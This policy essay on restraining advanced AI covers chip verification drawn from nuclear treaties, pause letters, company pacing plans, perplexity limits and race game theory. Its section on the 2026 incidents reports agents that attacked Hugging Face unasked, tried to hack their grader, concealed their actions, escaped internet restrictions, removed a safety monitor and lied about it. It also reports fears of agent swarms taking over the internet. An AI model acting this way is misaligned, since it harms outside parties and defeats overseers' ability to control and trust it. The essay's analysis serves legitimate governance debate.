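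Inspectors must also look for work that the developer did not declare. If a site's electricity use suggests that its chips did 100 units of work in a month, but the owner can account for only 70, inspectors would ask about the other 30. This is similar to checking whether uranium is missing from a nuclear plant, though electricity use is only a rough measure of what the chips did. Newer training methods make the task harder because a model often learns by practising tasks, so for long periods the chips are running the model just as they would for a customer.

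*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows a check from START, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories. At a data centre, both sides would watch for chips going in or out. The study rates this as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

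*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), points out that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether a country is diverting civilian material into weapons. In arms control, rivals check each other under rules they have negotiated. Those checks can be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests. A training limit between the United States and China would be arms control, even if it used the IAEA's accounting methods. Each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable data centres or trust equipment it did not control.

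Panda and McKeon say that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to checking compliance with nuclear agreements, and they expect the same for AI. They still want researchers to prepare the technical methods now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. That seems right, since negotiators who get a sudden political opening will not have years to invent an inspection system.

### What weakens control of chips

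Finding existing chips is the weakest part of the scheme. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings that housed only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites and relied on public information. Government inspectors with access to sales records would do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

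Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for training, a site of that size would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in under ten months. Satellites are therefore only just adequate for enforcing a limit as high as California's threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes registering any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is 1/625 the size of the smallest sites that satellites reliably detect.

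As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run will need fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting data centres will stop working sooner than tracking new chips or watching registered ones, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings and inspectors would have far more buildings to search.

Developers could also divide a training run among many small sites. Rahman finds that this could defeat several existing and proposed limits, but that the cost rises steeply as runs approach the frontier. Rahman recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and encouraging whistleblowers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such runs would also be harder to shut down, but add that export controls would remain useful.

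*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the most sceptical view to Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. The study says that frontier training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. Mueller's objection is strong against a permanent ban that covers small models, but weaker against a limit lasting several years on the largest models, which still need a great many chips that nobody can yet make in secret.

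Hiding a whole frontier data centre looks difficult too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could in principle be put under water, but that this would be much harder than other forms of evasion because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Underground sites would be easier to maintain.

This is good support for the claim that some restraints are easier to impose early. Every month of untracked production adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. Registering chips is also much cheaper than halting AI, and governments could start before agreeing on what to limit.

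### The uses of an imperfect comparison

Despite the many differences between AI and nuclear weapons, Hatz found 43 works in English that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They cover four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within countries. Critics usually object that AI is fast-changing software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, that people disagree about the risks, and that monitoring is difficult. Many also doubt the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

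Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as the mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted for AI, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, have revived the 1946 idea of placing a dangerous technology under international control. The differences can also be instructive. Nuclear accounting methods cannot deal with a stolen model file, which shows designers of chip controls that they must protect the files as well.

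Hatz's sample favours this conclusion because she included only works that engage with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. An author who thought the comparison useless would rarely have qualified. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it does not test whether the policies they draw from it would work.

Panda and LaRoche also consider nuclear history a useful starting point, but they argue that people who treat it as a template give the nuclear record too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under intense American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to get the bomb anyway. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came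 close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to copy only the treaty and the inspectors. Much of the restraint came from security guarantees, threats and high costs, and an AI treaty would need substitutes for them. Hatz also values this kind of cautionary lesson, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Gibbons is more concerned with how the comparison affects government. She argues that researchers have paid too little attention to who controls the technology, to safety, and to talk of a new Manhattan Project. She wants the US government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

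### "Manhattan Project 2"

Someone who hears AI compared to the bomb may conclude that governments should restrain AI, or that their own government should get it first. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached the second conclusion. Its 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as Gibbons notes. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". According to Angry Planet's podcast *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, President Trump and the Energy Department have repeatedly used a similar phrase. Trump's November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, also compared the mission to the Manhattan Project.

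Critics worry that such language encourages the race. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. The condition for accepting a halt, *r* × *L* > *G* + *c* × *O*, helps explain the worry. An official who sees AI as a kind of bomb will raise their estimates of both *L*, the loss in a catastrophe, and *O*, the loss if a rival cheats and gets ahead. The comparison therefore makes a halt less attractive to an official who mainly fears China, although it has the opposite effect on one who mainly fears losing control of AI.

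It is much harder to show that the comparison has caused anyone to race. AI companies were already competing for customers and investors before the commission reported. Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, does not depend on nuclear history. The slogan probably justifies the race more than it causes it, but a justification can still help officials get money for a project or dismiss objections to it.

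Announcing such a project can also provoke a rival. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but the commission published its recommendation, so Chinese officials can cite it as a reason to hurry, much as Szilard and Einstein cited German research in 1939.

Officials who call for a new Manhattan Project also tend to leave out that Germany had largely given up on building a bomb during the first one, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The most useful precedent for these officials may be how long the Allies took to learn that Germany had no bomb. The Allies found decisive evidence only in November 1944, in papers captured in Strasbourg, and they continued building their own bomb afterward.

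## What have the calls to slow advanced AI asked for, and what came of them?

By December 2026 no government had agreed to halt or slow the development of advanced AI, and no agreement bound the companies that build it. In 2023 most of the people asking for restraint worked outside the leading companies, but by the autumn of 2026 they included the heads of those companies, which kept releasing new models throughout.

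### Letters, statements and a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, later published a one-sentence statement about extinction. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement much shorter than its 2023 letter. Researchers at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, drafted a treaty in November 2025. Employees of the AI companies wrote a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026.

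| Document | Demand | Signatories | When the restraint ends | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | After at least six months | A public, verifiable pause by the companies, or else a government moratorium | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman and Amodei | It proposes no restraint | None | Wide attention, but no commitments |
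| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Over 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified | No government has adopted it |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence | None yet; the United States and China would lead | When development can go ahead without the danger | Chip tracking, inspection and legal bans | No government has adopted it |
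| Employee letter, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow frontier AI if necessary | 1,178 employees of AI companies | It proposes no restraint yet | Still to be designed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The pause letter came out eight days after GPT-4. Musk signed it and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

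That is a reasonable objection, and it fits Bostrom's argument that a pause achieves more if it comes late. But the letter also asked companies to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. In hindsight, that request looks better than the request for a pause. Companies did not need better models to write the protocols. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was still complaining that it made major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

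Altman and Amodei did not sign the pause letter, but both signed the extinction statement two months later. That statement puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but calls for no specific action, which must have made it easier to sign. Neither man signed the October 2025 statement, which does make a demand but doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or the public approved.

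MIRI's draft is by far the most specific of the five. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require governments to monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5's training used 66 times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban training on a scale that companies had already reached in 2025. An owner could leave up to 16 H100 chips unregistered, and that many would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. The drafters admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

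In June 2026 the companies themselves began asking for a way to slow down. Anthropic called for the option of a pause. A few days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* noted that this sat awkwardly with a goal OpenAI listed in the same post, building an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's appeal also came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", Scientific American reported.

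The employees' letter asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing frontier AI, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown. This is close to Carlsmith's advice to develop the ability to slow down before deciding when to use it.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did more to change the debate than any letter. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Martin's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds that they concealed what they were doing.

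Anthropic had such problems too. Its systems launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. In October, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

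The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for the date, so it is best read as an informed guess. The incidents do establish the narrower point that companies running routine tests did not have full control of their own systems.

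### Amodei's plan of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because of Hugging Face and because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly as a result of AI systems helping to build their successors. He wanted an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and would use it for alignment research on current models, which he called a gold mine of insight.

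His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of continuing access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
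3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and in October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. The second step is legally risky because a court may treat competitors that agree to hold back their products as a cartel, so Amodei wants the government's support. Altman had similarly said in July that a slowdown must not look like collusion or shut out smaller competitors.

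According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because safety concerns made it a bad time to do so. ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026), a Spanish-language report of the interview, says he called a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe unacceptable. That same week, Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%.

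Altman qualified his agreement, writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He said companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law, and needed the government mainly for international coordination. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will too. AI shares fell in the days after the essay, which gave the companies another reason to hesitate.

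### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused training of one of the models involved, and on 18 August it announced a larger slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's risk policy.

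The slowdown affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI paused this stage for two weeks on models it meant to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run, though smaller ones continued, as EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

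In September, after the agent escaped during training, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". At some point it also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman says the company now writes a "safety case", an argument that a model will stay under control, before any large reinforcement learning run that is expected to make a model much more capable.

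These pauses are the clearest examples so far of a leading AI company stopping planned work. They were short, and OpenAI alone decided when each began and ended. Its competitors had no obligation to join. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's hurry. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post finding that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

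### Five principles for a law

Eleven days after Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Unlike the first part, it addresses Congress, and it proposes five principles for legislation. A hostile Hot Air column, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), summarises the opening principles in some detail.

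- **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It must disclose serious incidents publicly, and show sensitive material to regulators or independent evaluators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government may block the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and may also block its training or internal use.
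- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to develop its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Before developers pass certain levels of capability, they have to show that safety has improved.

The first two principles apply before release, so they would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. This makes the proposal stricter than the transparency laws Anthropic had supported until then. Amodei had already conceded in June that such laws were not enough.

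He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and wants companies to remain open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the federal law.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an agency could extend the period. How much it slows development depends on how much better each model is than the last, because a company can keep doing research with the older model during the wait. Suppose the next model would take 120 days of work with the new model's help, and the new model works 1.2 times as fast as the old one. A wait of *w* days then delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/1.2) days, which is about 2 days for a 14-day wait and 15 for a 90-day wait. If the new model works twice as fast, the delays are 7 and 45 days.

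Suppose that a new model could produce its successor in ten days, ten times as fast as the old model could. A 60-day wait would lengthen the ten days to 64. The rule would therefore stop a company from going through several generations in a couple of months, which makes it a sensible design for preventing a runaway process. But it would do little to slow development at a moderate pace, so it is a weak tool for anyone who thinks the present pace is already too fast.

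Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. It also postponed its next model's *pretraining* from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

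Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Limits based on perplexity

If companies are to stop at a certain level of capability, they need an agreed way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, suggested using perplexity.

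*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. Its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower numbers are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

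OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict its own internal computer code. The percentages below are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
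| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki cannot predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a replacement for *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This method is becoming less reliable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The restraint would end when developers reached the milestone, whereas the 2023 letter specified only a number of months.

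He lists several weaknesses himself. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Reasoning step by step also makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

This last weakness is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite nearly three years of rapid progress between them. Almost all of that progress came after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, they could have built most of what they built by late 2025 without breaking the agreement. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, said that it catches gains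 from better methods, which a limit on computing power misses.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader essay on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

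The two companies differ mainly over who decides. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's essay relies on standards that developers agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. No other developer had publicly agreed to Pachocki's limits when his post came out, according to The Vanguard USA. Amodei has since welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

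### What governments answered

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Leicht reports that in August his administration refused to publish a long-awaited framework on access to frontier models. In late September, CBS News quoted Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on the pace of development. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so it may make his first step more common.

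China's government has been proposing international cooperation on AI for some time. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a world organisation for this, but he was at least as concerned that a few countries and companies might keep the technology to themselves as that it might advance too fast. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November. Beijing's statement called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A reporting channel could be very useful once something has gone wrong, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was after the Cuban missile crisis, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

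Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while still denying it advanced chips, and he supports three bills to tighten chip controls. The restrictions may give American negotiators something to offer, but they may also convince Chinese officials that a slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead, which is how the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan.

The American elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a group that wants strong action on AI. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto by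 Trump.

Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get past the filibuster, but that overriding a veto would be hard at today's level of concern. He expects more from popular measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and securing models against theft, and from attaching rules to bills that Congress has to pass. Voters are much more supportive of restraining AI than the president is. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

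### Critics who do not trust the companies

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) concentrates on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. Evaluators who are there only at a company's invitation will earn far less than the employees they work beside, and many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

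Events since September partly support Karpf's argument. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic did not let it examine how computing power was divided between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing the company's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). An employee would presumably face fewer obstacles. But Amodei's November essay asks for a legal requirement, which partly answers Karpf's main objection, and METR did publish findings that alarmed people.

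The training delay is even harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its 26 October filing for the share sale, then presented it a month later as an act of leadership. The writer thinks something was delayed, since lying in such a filing is risky, but notes that the models Anthropic sells came out as usual, including two released ten days before the shares began trading. Anthropic did give something up earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei says the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

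Other critics distrust regulation more than they distrust Anthropic. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that big companies can afford to comply with rules that would crush new competitors. It recalls that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, which did little harm in the end. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off. Hot Air claims that many of the auditors would be friends, relatives or beneficiaries of Anthropic's circle.

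The false alarm over GPT-2 is a good reason to ask for evidence, and in 2026 there is some, because the agents did escape. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, but that does not show that the rules would be bad. Congress could reduce the problem by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators, and by exempting companies that are far from the frontier. That would still leave Le Pogam's worry about officials, which is the same worry about concentrated power that makes Carlsmith wary of long halts.

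### Critics who want a halt

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports most of the five principles but thinks they fall far short. He believes risk reports help only if companies write them in good faith, and that any of the big developers could satisfy the letter of a law requiring them. He doubts mandatory tests would have much effect, since the major companies already test their models before release. He also objects to Amodei's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its rivals. He argues that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so makes everyone else move faster.

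Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, they disagree mainly about diplomacy and verification. If not, Amodei's case depends on the belief that companies like his can make superintelligence safe, and Mowshowitz finds no argument for that belief in Amodei's essay. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but he does not explain how it would find out in time that it was wrong.

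## Has the chance to restrain AI already passed?

Many people think it is too late to restrain AI, but for different reasons. Some say nobody can take back what researchers already know. Others point to rivals who would carry on, the number of people who already have the technology, or the money that depends on it. The newest reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

All of these obstacles are real, but whether it is too late to act depends on the measure. Nobody can recall the open-weight models that developers published last year, but governments might still be able to limit next year's models. They can also forbid superintelligence before anyone builds it, though they might not be able to enforce the ban.

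### Knowledge that nobody can take back

Torenberg makes this argument through a story. In his version of 1945, the atomic bomb belongs to the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons. Its head, Oppenheimer, calls President Truman, who is preparing to invade Japan, to say that two bombs are ready. But the company has conditions. It will either demonstrate a bomb over an uninhabited place or deliver one with a switch that disarms it near a city. Only the company can turn the switch off, and it will keep bombs of its own.

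In early 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Torenberg finds it reasonable to wish that nobody had invented nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. But he thinks the choice is "no longer whether to build such weapons", only whom to trust with them. He would rather trust the American government than a company.

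That follows in his story because Oppenheimer calls after a successful test, when Truman could decide only who would hold the bomb and what to do with it. No one has yet successfully tested a superintelligence. Torenberg's question is fair for the models that already exist, and somebody has to decide how armies may use them, but it doesn't show that anyone has to build the next ones.

His own present-day example also counts against him. He notes that the main American justification for the 2026 war with Iran was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and he asks how anyone who accepts that can treat AI as ordinary private property. But the war shows that, eighty years after Trinity, governments still care a great deal about who builds a bomb. Iranian physicists have understood the principle for decades, but other governments can still deny them the fissile material. Chips are a rough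 equivalent for frontier AI. Bombing is a terrible way to enforce a limit, which is a reason to agree on one earlier.

The libertarian magazine Reason trusts neither the company nor the government. It wants developers to build respect for liberty into the models themselves, much as privacy campaigners relied on encryption rather than official promises. It also opposes a moratorium. It recalls a 19th-century cartoon of a dead lineman tangled in electric wires, and argues that people were lucky nobody halted electricity in 1889.

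People could learn from accidents with electricity and cars, but perhaps not from accidents with a superintelligence. To build good behaviour into a model reliably, developers would have to solve the alignment problem, and most advocates of a halt want one to allow time for that.

### Rivals who will carry on

Alexander Karp (2023) called a halt "misguided" because he thought America's adversaries would not stop to debate the merits of a useful weapon, and any hesitation would harm America. He quoted the game theorist Thomas Schelling's remark that the power to hurt is bargaining power. On this view, even a country that hopes to negotiate should arm itself first. Karp did grant that worries about AI were "not unjustified", and he wanted barriers between AI programs and power grids, military networks and air traffic control.

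Karp disclosed that Palantir has a stake in the matter, since armies and intelligence agencies use its software to select targets. He has not changed his mind. In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point manifesto drawn from a book he wrote with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. In it, the company says that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The manifesto also repeats, almost word for word, the 2023 line about adversaries who will not pause for "theatrical debates".

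Some historical cases support Karp. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. Palantir took over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after employee protests led Google to decide in 2018 not to renew it. But Germany had largely given up on the bomb while the Allies were still racing to beat it, so a government needs to find out what its rival is doing. Karp's 2023 essay offers no evidence about any particular country's plans.

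Karp's argument is strongest against one country stopping on its own. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres in the United States until strong national safeguards were in place. Reason objects that this would give rivals "a dangerous advantage", and a rival that kept building would indeed gain on the United States. The objection is much weaker against a limit that binds both sides and lets each check that the other is complying.

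Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard's attempts at secrecy, questioned whether AI is an arms race. In a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, she imagined two players who each have ten units of wealth and can spend one to build a weapon. If only one player builds it, that player takes everything the other has, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

She then added a danger that comes from the weapon itself. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. A player that builds alone now gains 9 if all goes well and loses 11 if it doesn't, which averages out at −1. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

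| Your average result | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt, so each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. With Grace's numbers, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Each player should build if the chance is below 45% and hold off if it is above 90%, regardless of what the other does.

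The 45% threshold depends on the odd assumption that extinction is no worse than losing everything to the rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, a side whose rival holds back does better by holding back too once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is higher than that.

When the best choice is to copy the rival, each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. At a 50% chance of disaster, a player should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. So if officials in Washington and Beijing both believe Karp's "They will proceed", they may both race, even though each would have preferred to stop. Their prediction would then come true partly because they made it. Grace says people find races so natural that they expect an enemy to keep racing even when winning would kill it.

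Her essay also has a more elaborate model, in which two developers divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The example also assumes that half of your safety work protects the rival. Your best choice is then to put all your effort into safety, even though you will certainly lose the race, because the rival's AI will be halfway to safe when it wins.

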